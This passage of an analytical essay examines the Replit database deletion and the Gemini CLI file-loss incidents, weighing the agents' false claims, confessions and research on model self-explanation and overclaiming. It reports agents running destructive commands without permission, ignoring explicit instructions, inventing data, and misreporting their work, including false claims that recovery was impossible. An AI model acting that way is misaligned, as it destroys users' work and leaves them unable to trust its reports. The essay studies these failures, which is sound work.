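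Two of the instructions in *Replit_Agent.md* could have affected the agent's answer about rollback. One tells the agent that when a user only asks questions, it should answer them and take no additional actions, presumably so that it doesn't change code when someone only wants information. An agent that followed this rule strictly would answer a question about rollback from memory, without running `git log` or anything else. The other tells the agent to refer users who have issues with checkpoints or billing to Replit's support staff. That rule is mainly about money, but if the agent had applied it here, Lemkin would have reached someone who could look at the backups.

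The agent would probably have got the answer wrong if it relied only on its training data. The two Claude models it ran on were released on 22 May 2025, one day after Soto's article. A model's training data ends some time before its release, so the data for these models probably didn't cover the new feature. Any information it included about Replit would have described rollbacks that covered only code. Without search results, an agent relying on that information would say that rollback didn't support databases, which would be consistent with the information it had.

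The agent therefore deserves different amounts of blame for the three statements. It could probably have checked whether rollback covered databases, although this depends on whether it had web search. It may have been unable to test whether a rollback would work in this case, because the controls were in Lemkin's browser. If so, it should have told him that it didn't know and suggested that he try the rollback or ask Replit.

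The statement about destroying all versions is the hardest to excuse. It concerned the agent's own actions, which were recorded in its context window unless the harness had removed part of the session. That record would have contained commands that changed the database, but very probably no command that deleted Neon's history. The agent may have reasoned that the database was empty and no other copy existed, so all versions must be gone. But it told Lemkin that it had destroyed them, and missing documentation doesn't explain that.

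In a post quoted by 80 Level, Lemkin himself asked why the agent had lied, and then why it had not known how the feature worked. Ignorance is a better explanation than lying for what the agent told him about Replit's product, but not for what it told him about its own actions.

### Why a false "impossible" is costly

An agent that wrongly says a rollback is impossible gives the user no reason to try one, which is the easiest way to discover the mistake. The error can then last as long as the user believes it, whether the agent is lying, guessing or repeating something that used to be correct. A user who is wrongly told that a rollback will work tries it and finds out within minutes.

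If an agent wrongly says that data can't be recovered, waiting can also make that true. Neon typically kept up to seven days of history. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer and started to rebuild, the last good version of his records could have expired around 24 July. Replit still limits production database restores to the past seven days on its Core plan, which Lemkin had, and to 28 days on more expensive plans. On an ordinary disk, a deleted file can become unrecoverable sooner, because the system may reuse its space for the next thing the user saves.

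Rebuilding the data would also have complicated a later rollback, because a rollback discards everything that came after the checkpoint. If Lemkin had spent three days retyping contacts, he would have lost the new records when he rolled back to recover the old ones, unless he exported the new ones first.

According to Soto, returning to a checkpoint also returns the agent to the information it had at that time. After a successful rollback, its context window may no longer include the conversation in which it called the rollback impossible, so it could give the same wrong answer if the same thing happened again.

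The false claim delayed Lemkin by less than a day, though SaaStr's retrospective says it "nearly prevented data recovery". The Stack suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual. That criticism is partly fair, because the answer was in the quick-start guide and he had a lot to lose. But Replit sold its product to people who can't code, and the agent is the obvious place for them to ask how the platform works. In its 1 August announcement, Replit promised that the agent could "instantly answer your questions about Replit features".

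Lemkin told Fortune that if the same thing happened again, he would challenge the agent's claim that it had deleted the database and find out that it was wrong. Journalists should also have questioned the agent's claims. Analytics India Magazine reported that there was "no way to reverse the operation" and cited what it called the agent's own logs as confirmation, though these were chat messages. On 23 July, five days after the rollback had worked, Athrappully still wrote that Lemkin had no ability to roll back the changes.

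## Gemini CLI: files reported as moved to a folder that could not be found

Gemini CLI probably moved Anuraag Gupta's files to the wrong place rather than deleting them. It then seems to have failed to find them and told him that they were gone for good. A Hacker News comment, copied on the site frontpage, quotes a correction that Gupta later posted on GitHub: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search". The root is the top level of the drive, several folders above the desktop where he had been working.

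The correction comes second-hand from a commenter called suttontom, who linked to Gupta's post. It is still fairly good evidence, because Gupta had nothing to gain from admitting the mistake and the correction fits the rest of the session much better than deletion does. Suttontom also accused Gupta of creating "a false story", which is harsh because Gupta had believed what the agent told him. According to the quoted correction, the agent's replies and a later analysis by Gemini and Claude had sent him "down a bad rabbit hole".

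The incident catalogues are out of date. The AI Incident Database's Incident 1178, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, still describes a permanent deletion, and the OECD entry still refers to "irreversible data loss".

### The session, command by command

Gupta was using Gemini CLI on Windows with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model, according to Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025). He had set up a separate folder, `claude-code-experiments`, for his tests, so little else was at risk.

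He asked the agent to rename "the folder you are in" to "AI CLI experiments" and to move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project". He didn't specify where the second folder should go. WinBuzzer took him to mean a folder inside the current one, but the agent decided to create it next to the current folder, and therefore outside it. That choice led to much of the later trouble.

The agent first reported that it couldn't rename the directory it was in. This was correct, because Windows normally stops you from renaming a folder while a running program is using it as its working directory. The agent then proposed a different approach and ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The `mkdir` command creates a folder, and `..` means the folder one level up, in this case the desktop.

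Next the agent ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk is a wildcard that matches every file in the current folder. A commenter called clippyplz pointed out that it doesn't match subfolders, but the agent seems to have expected it to match them too. When the agent read the project folder again, the files were gone but the subfolders were still there. It moved the subfolders separately and reported that the job was done.

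Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to reverse the moves, but its attempts failed. In its last message, the agent confessed to "gross incompetence" and called the loss irreversible.

Its statements to Gupta were of very different quality:

| What the agent told Gupta | What it had to go on | Whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| It couldn't rename the folder it was in | Apparently a failed attempt | Yes |
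| It had moved the files to the new folder | Two commands with no visible error, and no files left in the project folder | The files had moved, but to the wrong place |
| It could see only inside the project directory | The limits on its file tools | Only for those tools |
| The `mkdir` command had probably failed silently | A folder it couldn't find | Very probably not |
| The data was lost irreversibly | Failed attempts to move the files back | No, according to Gupta's correction |

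### The usual explanation, with three files

According to Gupta's write-up, which the press followed, `mkdir` failed, so `move` had no destination folder. When someone moves a single file to a name that doesn't exist, Windows gives the file that name.

Suppose the project folder contains budget.txt, notes.txt and plan.txt. The first move turns budget.txt into a file called "anuraag_xyz project", with no extension. The second gives notes.txt the same name, overwriting the budget, and the third gives plan.txt that name, overwriting the notes. Only the plan is left, in a file whose name looks like a folder's.

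Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* repeated the claim that only the last file had survived. Gupta had been more careful, warning readers that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool worked and had written the analysis with the help of AI. He also asked experts whether it was accurate.

Several commenters on Hacker News disagreed. Layer8 and Ukv both wrote that `move` refuses a wildcard when the destination folder is missing, and stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file." This is consistent with the command's built-in help, reprinted by CodeProject, which limits new file names to cases where the user is "moving only one file". If `mkdir` had failed, the budget, notes and plan should all have stayed where they were, and the agent would have seen them when it reread the project folder.

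The `move` command should also have prompted for confirmation before overwriting a file. According to Microsoft, it does so unless it runs from a batch script, a saved list of commands. A commenter called fireattack moved a file onto an existing one and posted the resulting prompt, which offered "Yes/No/All". Layer8 suggested that the agent might have avoided the prompt by running its commands from a batch script. But Google's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)* describes the harness passing each command to cmd.exe, the traditional Windows command line, with the option `/c`. It is less clear whether `move` prompts for confirmation when run this way, so the missing prompt is weaker evidence than the refusal.

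Nobody found the leftover file either. Clippyplz noted that overwriting would have left a file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, but the command output showed no such file. Gupta's write-up put the leftover file in the project folder. Another commenter, crazygringo, thought this was a slip, because the two dots in the path refer to the folder above. The agent described the project folder as empty by the end, so the difference matters little.

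The empty project folder is another problem for the usual explanation. Windows can't move a folder into a file. If the wildcard move had left a file with the destination's name, the agent's later attempts to move the subfolders should have failed, leaving them in the project folder.

Gupta's write-up cited Microsoft's page on `move` for the renaming rule, but three commenters couldn't find the rule there. It does hold for a single file, and tldr's *move*, a short reference page, includes it. The mistake was applying it to a wildcard that matched several files.

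### What commenters said about move

The commenters contradicted one another partly because some were discussing moving one file and others moving several. Those who replied that Linux behaves the same way were right about one file. A commenter called do_not_redeem then tried the Linux equivalent, `mv`, with three files and a missing folder, and posted the error message from the failed move. Fireattack posted real output from Windows, but only for single files.

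One disagreement was about the command the agent ran. Llm_nerd wrote that on Windows a wildcard move creates the missing folder, and that this was "easily verified", but posted no output. Layer8 and Ukv posted no complete test either, but they quoted the same error message word for word and the built-in help supports them, so their version is more believable.

Gupta probably started Gemini CLI from PowerShell, the newer Windows command line, while the harness ran the agent's commands through cmd.exe. If PowerShell ran them instead, `move` would have been an alias for its Move-Item command. Microsoft explains that when the destination folder is missing, Move-Item renames the first item to the folder's name, then displays an error because a file with that name already exists. The budget would be renamed, and the notes and plan would stay where they were.

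None of these alternatives destroys any of the three files:

| Version of events | Where the three files end up | Fit with the session |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta's write-up | One survives under the folder's name and two are destroyed | Poor: nobody saw the leftover file |
| Layer8 and Ukv | All three stay in the project folder | Poor: the files had gone from there |
| Llm_nerd | All three are in a new folder on the desktop | Poor: Gupta found no such folder |
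| PowerShell's Move-Item | One gets the folder's name and two stay | Poor: no files stayed |
| `mkdir` created the folder in the wrong place | All three are in that folder | Good: Gupta later found his files in `C:\` |

### How the files could have ended up in C:\

The files left the project folder, so `move` almost certainly had a real folder to put them in. If so, `mkdir` succeeded but created the folder somewhere other than the desktop, and `move` resolved its destination to the same wrong place. Ukv inferred this from the output. Daxfohl also thought the files had to be somewhere and suggested the root folder, apparently without having seen Gupta's correction.

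Gupta does not specify whether the files were directly in `C:\` or in a folder there. A folder is more likely, because Windows by default lets ordinary users create folders but not files directly in `C:\`.

Only the destination of the move was wrong. If cmd.exe had simply started in the wrong folder, the asterisk would have matched the files in that folder, and Gupta's files would have stayed where they were.

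The quotation marks are the most likely cause. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. Node.js can start other programs through a function called `spawn`. On Windows, `spawn` by default puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside an argument, because many Windows programs require one there, but cmd.exe treats the backslash as ordinary text. In a GitHub bug report about a different Node.js program, a user wanted to print "Hello World!" with the quotation marks but got `\"Hello World!\"`.

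If Gemini CLI used `spawn` in this way, cmd.exe would have received the agent's first command as `mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"`. This path starts with a backslash, so Windows would have read it from the root of the current drive. The two dots, which normally mean one level up, have no effect at the root, so the command would have created `C:\anuraag_xyz project`. The destination in the `move` command had the same quotation marks, so it would have become the same path. The files would have arrived intact in a folder where neither Gupta nor the agent had any reason to look.

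This could also explain why the agent failed to reverse the moves. An obvious command for reversing them would be `move "..\anuraag_xyz project\*" .`, in which the final dot means the current folder. With the extra backslashes, the first path would end in `*\`. Windows would look for a folder named `*`, which can't exist, and report an error. The agent would have concluded that the files were gone, although they were still where its earlier command had put them.

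The explanation holds only if the agent left the subfolders' names unquoted in the later moves, as people usually do when a name has no spaces. If the agent had quoted them, Windows would have looked for the subfolders in `C:\` and failed to find them.

Nobody appears to have reproduced the fault in the July 2025 version of Gemini CLI, so the cause has not been established. A different fault in the same tool provides some related evidence. In *fix(core): prefer pwsh.exe over Windows PowerShell 5.1*, kaluchi (2026) proposed a change to Gemini CLI because commands containing double quotation marks were failing on Windows. The harness was using PowerShell by then, and PowerShell was removing the marks.

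Gupta's agent was moving files, but users of Cursor have reported much worse results from similar faults in commands that delete them. In the forum post *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user describes an agent that tried to delete one empty folder through `cmd /c`. By the user's account, the nested quotation marks turned the target into `C:\`, and the command deleted about 200 GB. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, an attempt to delete a temporary folder reached the root of drive D, and Windows logged about 210,000 file deletions in some 40 seconds. These are users' own diagnoses of a different harness, so they don't prove what happened to Gupta, but they make it believable that a misread quotation mark could send a command to the root of a drive.

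Commenters proposed several other causes. Ukv suggested that the harness reached the project through a link stored in Gemini's own program folder, so `..` led to the wrong parent. A similar link directly under `C:\` would produce the right result, but there is no evidence that one existed. Gwynforthewyn wondered whether a security limit had blocked `mkdir` because the desktop was outside the project, which would have left the files without a destination folder. Daxfohl also considered whether the harness had deleted the files after detecting that the destination was out of bounds, but Gupta's discovery rules that out.

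Another commenter, furyofantares, advised against spaces in folder names but thought the space hadn't contributed here. But the agent needed quotation marks only because of the space, so if they caused the problem, the space did contribute.

### What the agent could have known about the files

According to Google's documentation from early July 2025, the information the shell tool returned to the model after each command included the directory in which it ran, its normal output, its error output and its exit code. Google advised checking the error fields and the exit code to see whether a command had worked.

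Gupta's write-up suggested that the many error codes `mkdir` can return might have confused the agent. As gwynforthewyn replied, a program normally only has to check whether the exit code is zero.

Which explanation is right affects how bad the agent's report of success was. If `mkdir` failed, the agent's context window should have contained an error message and a non-zero exit code when it told Gupta that the files were in the new folder. In that case, its report contradicted information it already had.

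If `mkdir` created the folder in `C:\`, the context window would have contained no sign of an error. A successful `mkdir` prints nothing and returns zero. The `move` command prints the number of files moved, as in fireattack's failed test, which ended with "0 file(s) moved". In the three-file example, that number would have been three. The agent would then have been right that the files had moved and wrong only about their location, which could have been checked.

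The second version is much better supported, so the famous false statement in the Gemini case was probably a reasonable interpretation of misleading output. A small doubt remains because Google's documentation can't show that every field reached the model in Gupta's session.

The agent's statements about the search are harder to defend. It told Gupta more than once that it could see only inside the project directory, and later that security constraints prevented it from searching anywhere else. This was true of its file tools, which Google restricted to a root directory, usually the folder where the user had started the program. The agent therefore couldn't have used `list_directory`, the file tool that lists a folder's contents, on the desktop.

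The shell tool, however, could reach beyond the project directory. The agent had just used it to create a folder outside the project and move files there. It could have run `dir ..`, which lists the folder above the current one. Clippyplz noticed that the agent's readiness to work around its limits contradicted what it had told Gupta about them. The agent's own earlier commands, which were in its context, were evidence against its statement.

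Finding the files would have taken one more command. In the three-file example, `dir C:\budget.txt /s` searches the whole drive for `budget.txt`. The command contains no quotation marks, so the suspected fault wouldn't have affected it. Google says the tools typically ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, so Gupta might have had to approve the search, but he would almost certainly have agreed.

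The agent's final message was therefore right that it could not find the files, but "I have lost your data" was false. The agent did not have enough evidence for that claim or for calling the failure irreversible. It could have checked, but its stated reason for not checking was a technical limit it had already bypassed. As with Lemkin's rollback, the false claim gave the user a reason to stop looking. In his correction, Gupta thanks another GitHub user, amensel, for flagging the problem, so he may not have searched the rest of the drive until someone else questioned the story.

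### Whether a read-after-write check would have caught the error

Gupta's write-up recommended a read-after-write check, in this case looking for the new folder before moving anything into it. WinBuzzer reported that the agent never performed such a check. The agent didn't check that the files had reached the new folder, but it did read the project folder after the wildcard move and saw that the files were gone and the subfolders were still there.

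Reading the destination would have been a good idea under either explanation. Whether it caught the error would have depended on how the agent did it:

| Check after `mkdir` | If `mkdir` had failed | If the folder was in `C:\` because of the quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the exit code with zero | Catches the error | Misses it |
| Use `list_directory` on the desktop | Refused, because the desktop is outside the project | Refused for the same reason |
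| Run `dir ..` | Catches the error | Catches the error |
| Run `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | Catches the error | Finds the folder in `C:\` and may seem to confirm success |

The last check is probably the one a programmer would think of first, but it could have made things worse. The harness would have added the same backslashes to the `dir` command, so Windows would have looked in `C:\` and found the folder there. The heading of the listing would have shown the folder's real location, but an agent checking only whether the folder existed could easily have missed that. A read-after-write check is much less useful when the same fault affects both the read and the write. Listing the desktop with `dir ..` avoids this because the command needs no quotation marks.

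Other precautions would have helped less. HocusLocus recommended always ending a destination folder's name with a backslash, so that Windows doesn't treat it as a new file name. This worked in Fireattack's test with a single file, where `move` reported that it couldn't find the path and left the file alone. The backslash protects against the accident in Gupta's write-up, but files could still be moved to a real folder in the wrong place. If the name also needs quotation marks, the backslash comes directly before the closing one, and the second Cursor report attributes the deletions on drive D to that combination.

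Some commenters recommended running coding agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage they can do. Daxfohl replied that this wouldn't have helped, because the loss happened inside the project folder, and called for a reliable way to undo any sequence of changes. Daxfohl assumed the agent had deleted the files. A sandbox that blocked writing outside the project should have stopped the wildcard move and left the files where they were. But an undo feature that restored the project folder from a saved copy would have worked whether the files had been overwritten or only misplaced.

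One commenter wondered why anyone would ask a language model to move files. Theshrike79 answered that the agent then "knows they were moved" and can update any code that refers to them. If the agent had done this in Gupta's session, it would have pointed the code to a desktop folder that didn't exist. It didn't get that far because Gupta looked for the folder himself.

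## What the agents' confessions are worth as evidence

Both agents eventually blamed themselves, and the press quoted their confessions widely. A person's admission of something serious is usually good evidence because making it can harm them. That is partly why Masad's statement about the deletion is believable. A coding agent has no job or money to lose by admitting fault, so its harsh self-criticism doesn't make the rest of its account more reliable.

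### What the agents wrote

Replit's agent confessed several times, and to more than the deletion. Gil reports that a day or two before the deletion, it admitted to being "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing what Lemkin had explicitly told it not to do.

80 Level transcribes the fullest version of the later confession. The agent called its conduct "a catastrophic error in judgment". It wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty", and that it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle reported no changes. When Lemkin questioned it further, it wrote that it had destroyed all production data, and that he had immediately replied "No", "Stop" and "You didn't even ask", but that it was already too late.

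In another message, quoted by Futurism, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and called the result "catastrophic beyond measure". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin then asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. It answered 95, according to Tom's Hardware.

Gemini CLI confessed in a single message after failing to find the files. The message, as printed in Mashable, opens, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." The agent wrote that a review of its commands confirmed its "gross incompetence". It said the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and the later `move` commands, which it had "misinterpreted as successful", had sent the files "to an unknown location". It added that security constraints prevented it from searching more widely, that it had lost Gupta's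 data and that the failure was irreversible.

### Records, causes and motives

The confessions mix reports of what the agents could read in the session, such as commands and error messages, with guesses about what caused the loss and claims about the agents' own motives or feelings. A reader can check the reports against a log and the guesses against how the software works, but the claims about motives or feelings are much harder to check.

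| Statement | Kind of content | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: it ran `db:push` without permission | Session record | Plausible, but no log confirms it |
| Replit: Drizzle reported no changes | Session record | Plausible, and a reason to doubt that this push deleted anything |
| Replit: its command destroyed the data | Cause | The agent did delete the data, but perhaps with a different command |
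| Replit: it panicked | Motive or feeling | Nothing published can test it |
| Gemini: the project folder was empty | Session record | Probably right |
| Gemini: `mkdir` had failed silently | Cause | Very probably wrong |
| Gemini: it had misread the moves as successful | Session record and cause | Probably wrong, because the files had moved |
| Gemini: the loss was irreversible | Prediction | Wrong, by Gupta's later correction |

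If the agent quoted Lemkin's "No" and "Stop" accurately, he was at his screen when it ran the push. The exchange probably happened in the early hours of 18 July, after the batch job had failed and the queries had come back empty. In that case the push came after the loss and couldn't have caused it. Lemkin might instead have objected on the evening of 17 July without realising the database was now empty. But he posted the next day as if he didn't know what had happened since his last session, which makes the later time more likely.

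In its confession, Gemini CLI withdrew its mostly true report that the files had moved and said it had misread a failure as a success. It also accused itself of "gross incompetence", which was harsher than its own explanation justified. If a command had failed silently, the agent would have been careless not to check the result, but it would have had no sign of the failure.

The most careful part of either confession is Gemini CLI's statement that the `mkdir` command "likely" failed. Gemini CLI was right to present this as a guess, but WinBuzzer's summary left out the word "likely".

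The severity score of 95 adds almost nothing. Neither the agent nor Lemkin seems to have defined what 0, 50 or 100 meant, or whether the score measured the damage or the disobedience. If it measured the damage, it depended on the agent's false belief that the data was gone for good. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin later played the incident down, saying the data was real but the app was a demo. The agent had also just called its actions catastrophic, so the score mostly repeats its previous message, and a low score would have contradicted it.

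"Panicked" could mean that the agent felt something like fear, or only that it acted hastily after an unexpected result. A log could support only the second meaning, for example by showing that the agent ran a destructive command without first investigating the empty queries. The agent's stated motives also changed. It called itself lazy and deceptive when Lemkin was complaining about fake data, and said it had panicked when he was complaining about the deletion. The motives may differ because the events were different, but each also fit the complaint the agent was answering.

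*Beyond Bullshit* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots lack the abilities, as speakers and as moral agents, that a morally serious apology requires. That may be right, but it doesn't settle whether a confession is useful as evidence, because an agent can correctly name the command it ran even if its apology is worthless.

### How a model produces a confession

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the harness sends the model the conversation, including the question, and the model writes a likely continuation, as it does for any other message. It has no separate record of its reasons to consult. If it wrote out reasoning before acting, the harness may have kept or discarded that text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) says that models' explanations are often plausible but "may not bear any relationship to the computation" behind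 the decision.

In the example of the twelve invoices, the log shows that the copy command failed on invoice 7 because of a permission error. If the user asks "What happened to invoice 7?", the model will probably find the error line and report it. If the user asks "Why did you delete invoice 7?", the model should correct the false claim in the question, but it may instead apologise for a deletion that never happened. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them.

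Lemkin's question about the deletion also contained the accusation, and the agent's answer repeated most of it. Before he pressed it, the agent had written only that something must have cleared the data since his last login. It may then have reread the session and found its own command, or it may have adopted his accusation. The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts, so it isn't clear whether he or the agent first used the word "panicked".

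The model could easily have produced the word without his help. Its training text contains many accounts by people who broke something at work, and "I panicked" is a common excuse in them. A reader called edzieba commented under the Tom's Hardware article that a model asked for its reasoning can draw on the excuses in its training text to produce a plausible one.

Lemkin may not have questioned the model that did the damage. According to Heise, the confession apparently came from Claude Sonnet 4, which he was by then using instead of Opus 4 because of cost and performance. Nobody has published which model ran which command, but if Opus 4 ran the destructive one, "I panicked" was Sonnet 4's guess about another model's behaviour.

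A model may have some access to the process behind its earlier actions. When the same model continues the same conversation, it can draw on its internal processing of the earlier text, which might include traces of why it chose a command. Experiments are needed to determine whether models can report such traces accurately.

### Edwards's argument and the reply

The best-known case against questioning an agent about its mistakes is Benj Edwards's *Why It's a Mistake to Ask Chatbots About Their Mistakes*, which Ars Technica published in August 2025. It uses Lemkin's rollback as an example. Edwards argued that people treat a chatbot as a consistent person who knows itself, when it is a program that generates text to fit a prompt. The program can't inspect its own workings, and what it writes about its abilities comes largely from its training data, which may describe older systems.

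Edwards added that the model is usually only one of several parts in a chat product and may have no information about the others. The model in Lemkin's session, for instance, didn't run the database or store the database's history. Edwards also pointed out that a frightened user who asks whether everything is gone is likely to get an answer that confirms the fear.

Commenters had a similar argument on Hacker News under Gupta's post, in comments copied on frontpage. One, chowells, asked why anyone would question these tools about their actions, since they can only act out how a human might answer. Another, gpm, agreed that models can't examine their own thinking but replied that they can still read the context window. Some tools don't show the user everything the model receives, so the model may have access to more information about what happened than the user does. The text can also be so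 long that asking the model is much quicker than reading it.

Asking the model what it received could help a user find faults in the harness. Gpm had seen tools that didn't show the model whether a command had failed, cut off the command's output, or left out a file the user had asked them to send.

Ilikepi objected that the model had gone wrong with all of this text in front of it, so rereading the text seemed unlikely to help. Gpm answered that choosing the right action and explaining a wrong one are different tasks. As evidence, gpm posted part of a session in which Claude deleted a whole source file while trying to remove one function, noticed the mistake unprompted and restored the file. This is only one example, but it shows that an agent can sometimes recognise its own error from the log.

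Nullc's objection is harder to answer. Nullc suggested inventing a conversation in which the model does something odd, then asking the model why, and predicted that it would supply a motive for an action it never took. If so, a model can write a convincing account of its motives from the text of the conversation alone, and a user can't tell from the account whether it is based on anything else.

Edwards and gpm were mostly talking about different kinds of statements by the agents. Edwards's argument works well against the claim that rollback was impossible, which concerned Replit's product, and against "I panicked". It is weaker against the agent's statement that it had run `db:push`, which the agent could have copied from its context window. Gpm described the model's explanations as guesses and never claimed they revealed its motives.

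Asking an agent to "list the commands you ran in the last hour, with their output" is more useful than asking "Why did you do this to me?", because only the first request gives the agent something to copy and the user something to check.

### What experiments show about self-explanations

Agents' reports are unreliable even when they only have to copy from the record of what they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to review sets of files, some containing planted defects. An agent's context window records which files it opened, so the researchers could compare its final report with what it had done. In 67.9% of runs, agents left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or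 didn't mention the unread files.

The experiment is a serious problem for gpm's argument because it shows that having the truth in context doesn't guarantee an accurate report. It doesn't refute the argument, though. The agents were reporting on finished work and nobody had challenged them, so a direct question such as "Which files did you not open?" might have produced better answers.

In *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (April 2025), the research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 without giving it a tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway. When testers questioned these claims, it frequently made up more details to defend them, including code it had supposedly run on its own laptop. In one conversation, it gave a number and said it had tested that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, the model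 blamed a copying mistake.

One of Transluce's proposed explanations is particularly relevant to the confessions. The o3 model wrote out its reasoning before answering, but that reasoning was no longer in its context window in later turns. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model could no longer read its reasoning, and it often made something up instead of admitting this.

Unlike o3, which defended itself when challenged, the agents in the July incidents confessed. Models can also confess when they have nothing to confess. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a test based on AuditBench, a benchmark for detecting behaviours that developers have deliberately trained into a model. The researchers questioned three models without that training about four such behaviours, including inventing citations and promoting themselves, and asked each model 40 questions per behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct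 confessed on 31 of the 160 questions, or about 19%. The other two, both newer Qwen models, confessed on one and four questions.

Some of the 31 confessions may have been partly true, since ordinary models do sometimes invent citations. The questions also concerned general habits, whereas Lemkin asked about a specific event. Still, the large gap between the models suggests that language models can avoid false confessions. The test didn't include Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their rates could be closer to the highest or the lowest in the test.

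Tests of introspection, a model's ability to report its own internal states, give more mixed results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. This model did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. This suggests that the first model used some information about itself that an outside observer lacked. Edwards cited the same research for its finding that self-prediction failed on more complex tasks.

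The survey contrasts this with work by Song and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models, so the study found no sign of special self-knowledge.

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a model's behaviour, so it is hard to check whether the model's explanations are right. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by creating the internal state that the model has to report. The experimenters add a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's internal processing. They tell the model that someone may have injected a "thought" and ask whether it notices one. In control trials, they inject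 nothing.

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and named the concept correctly. In the capitals example, it reported an injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer. But it also called the thought "overly intense", and the paper warns that details like this may be embellishments. An agent's confession could likewise correctly report that an empty query prompted its next command, then add "I panicked" because it makes a better story.

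Another way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the example of a model that makes a coding error, supposedly because some parameter names are misleading. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) applies this approach to decisions such as whether to halt a deployment. When the researchers classed a model's reasoning as weighing expected costs and benefits, changing the situation shifted its decision in the predicted direction in 59% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. But the models' explanations didn't mention some changes that strongly affected their decisions.

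Replit could in principle have run this kind of test on the agent's claim that it panicked. Its engineers could have restored the session to the point just before the destructive command and let the agent continue, perhaps a hundred times with the empty query results and a hundred times with normal ones. If the agent ran the command equally often in both cases, the empty results weren't the reason. The test wouldn't show whether the agent felt panic, but it would test whether the empty results led to the deletion, which is the part of the explanation that matters for preventing another.

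The studies support a narrower version of Edwards's claim. A model has some access to information about itself, and training may improve its reports. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found evidence that a model trained to explain itself could describe its own behaviour better than the target it was trained on. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also argues that models' explanations help to predict what they will do. But none of these results shows that an agent can reliably report why it ran a command when it is accused hours into a session, so Edwards's advice was sound for the two confessions in July 2025.

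### How an overstated confession misleads

An agent can do harm by exaggerating its guilt. In both incidents, the exaggeration included a false claim that the data was gone for good, which discouraged the user from looking for it.

The agent's mistake about rollback also misled people who weren't in the conversation. On 23 July, several days after the successful rollback, Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that "Everything was lost". Several commenters then criticised Lemkin for keeping no backups, a judgement based partly on the agent's mistake.

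A confession can also lead people to stop investigating too early. "I panicked and ran `db:push`" includes a culprit, a command and a motive, so it sounds complete, and someone who accepts it has little reason to check whether an earlier push or a test run emptied the database. The motive also suggests the wrong fixes, such as telling the agent to stay calm or repeating the order not to touch anything, rather than separating the live database from the development copy.

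Gupta's case shows how an agent's wrong diagnosis can spread. The agent guessed that `mkdir` had failed, Gupta used AI to help write an account based on that guess, and the press repeated it. A developer who relied on the write-up would have made the agent check the exit code of `mkdir`. If the quotation marks were the real problem, that code was zero, so the check would have passed and the next user's files would also have gone to `C:\`.

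## Whether the false statements were lies

Lemkin said that Replit's agent had admitted to lying on purpose. Models produce confessions so easily that this admission is weak evidence that it did. A better test is to decide what "lie" means and then check what information each agent had when it made its statement.

### What makes a false statement a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as saying something the speaker believes to be false, with the intention that the listener believe it. In the example of the twelve invoices, a human assistant who misread the error line and reported that all twelve were in the archive would be making a mistake, while one who read the line correctly and made the same report, hoping nobody would check, would be lying.

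Under the traditional definition, lying requires a statement, so leaving something out isn't a lie. When Replit's agent told Lemkin that his database appeared empty without mentioning its own part in that, the omission may have been deceptive, but it wasn't a lie in this sense.

Misleading someone with a true statement, which philosophers call paltering, isn't lying either. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, though she had a date with him the night before. An agent that writes "the tests passed" after testing the code only on records it invented may be doing something similar.

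According to the abstract of *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers have rejected part of this definition, arguing that a lie doesn't require an intention to deceive. On their view, someone who calls a language model a liar wouldn't have to show that it intended to deceive, but would still have to show that it believed something other than what it wrote.

Researchers who test AI systems often use definitions of deception that don't depend on consciousness. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks that measures deception by agents, counts an agent as deceptive when it misrepresents the situation "in pursuit of its objectives". This functional definition replaces the speaker's belief with the information available to the agent, and the speaker's intention with an objective.

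An objective in this sense can be a pattern in the model's behaviour, even if the model doesn't consciously want anything. For example, its false statements might tend to make a task look finished and become rarer when there is nothing to gain. Researchers can detect such a pattern by counting the false statements in each situation.

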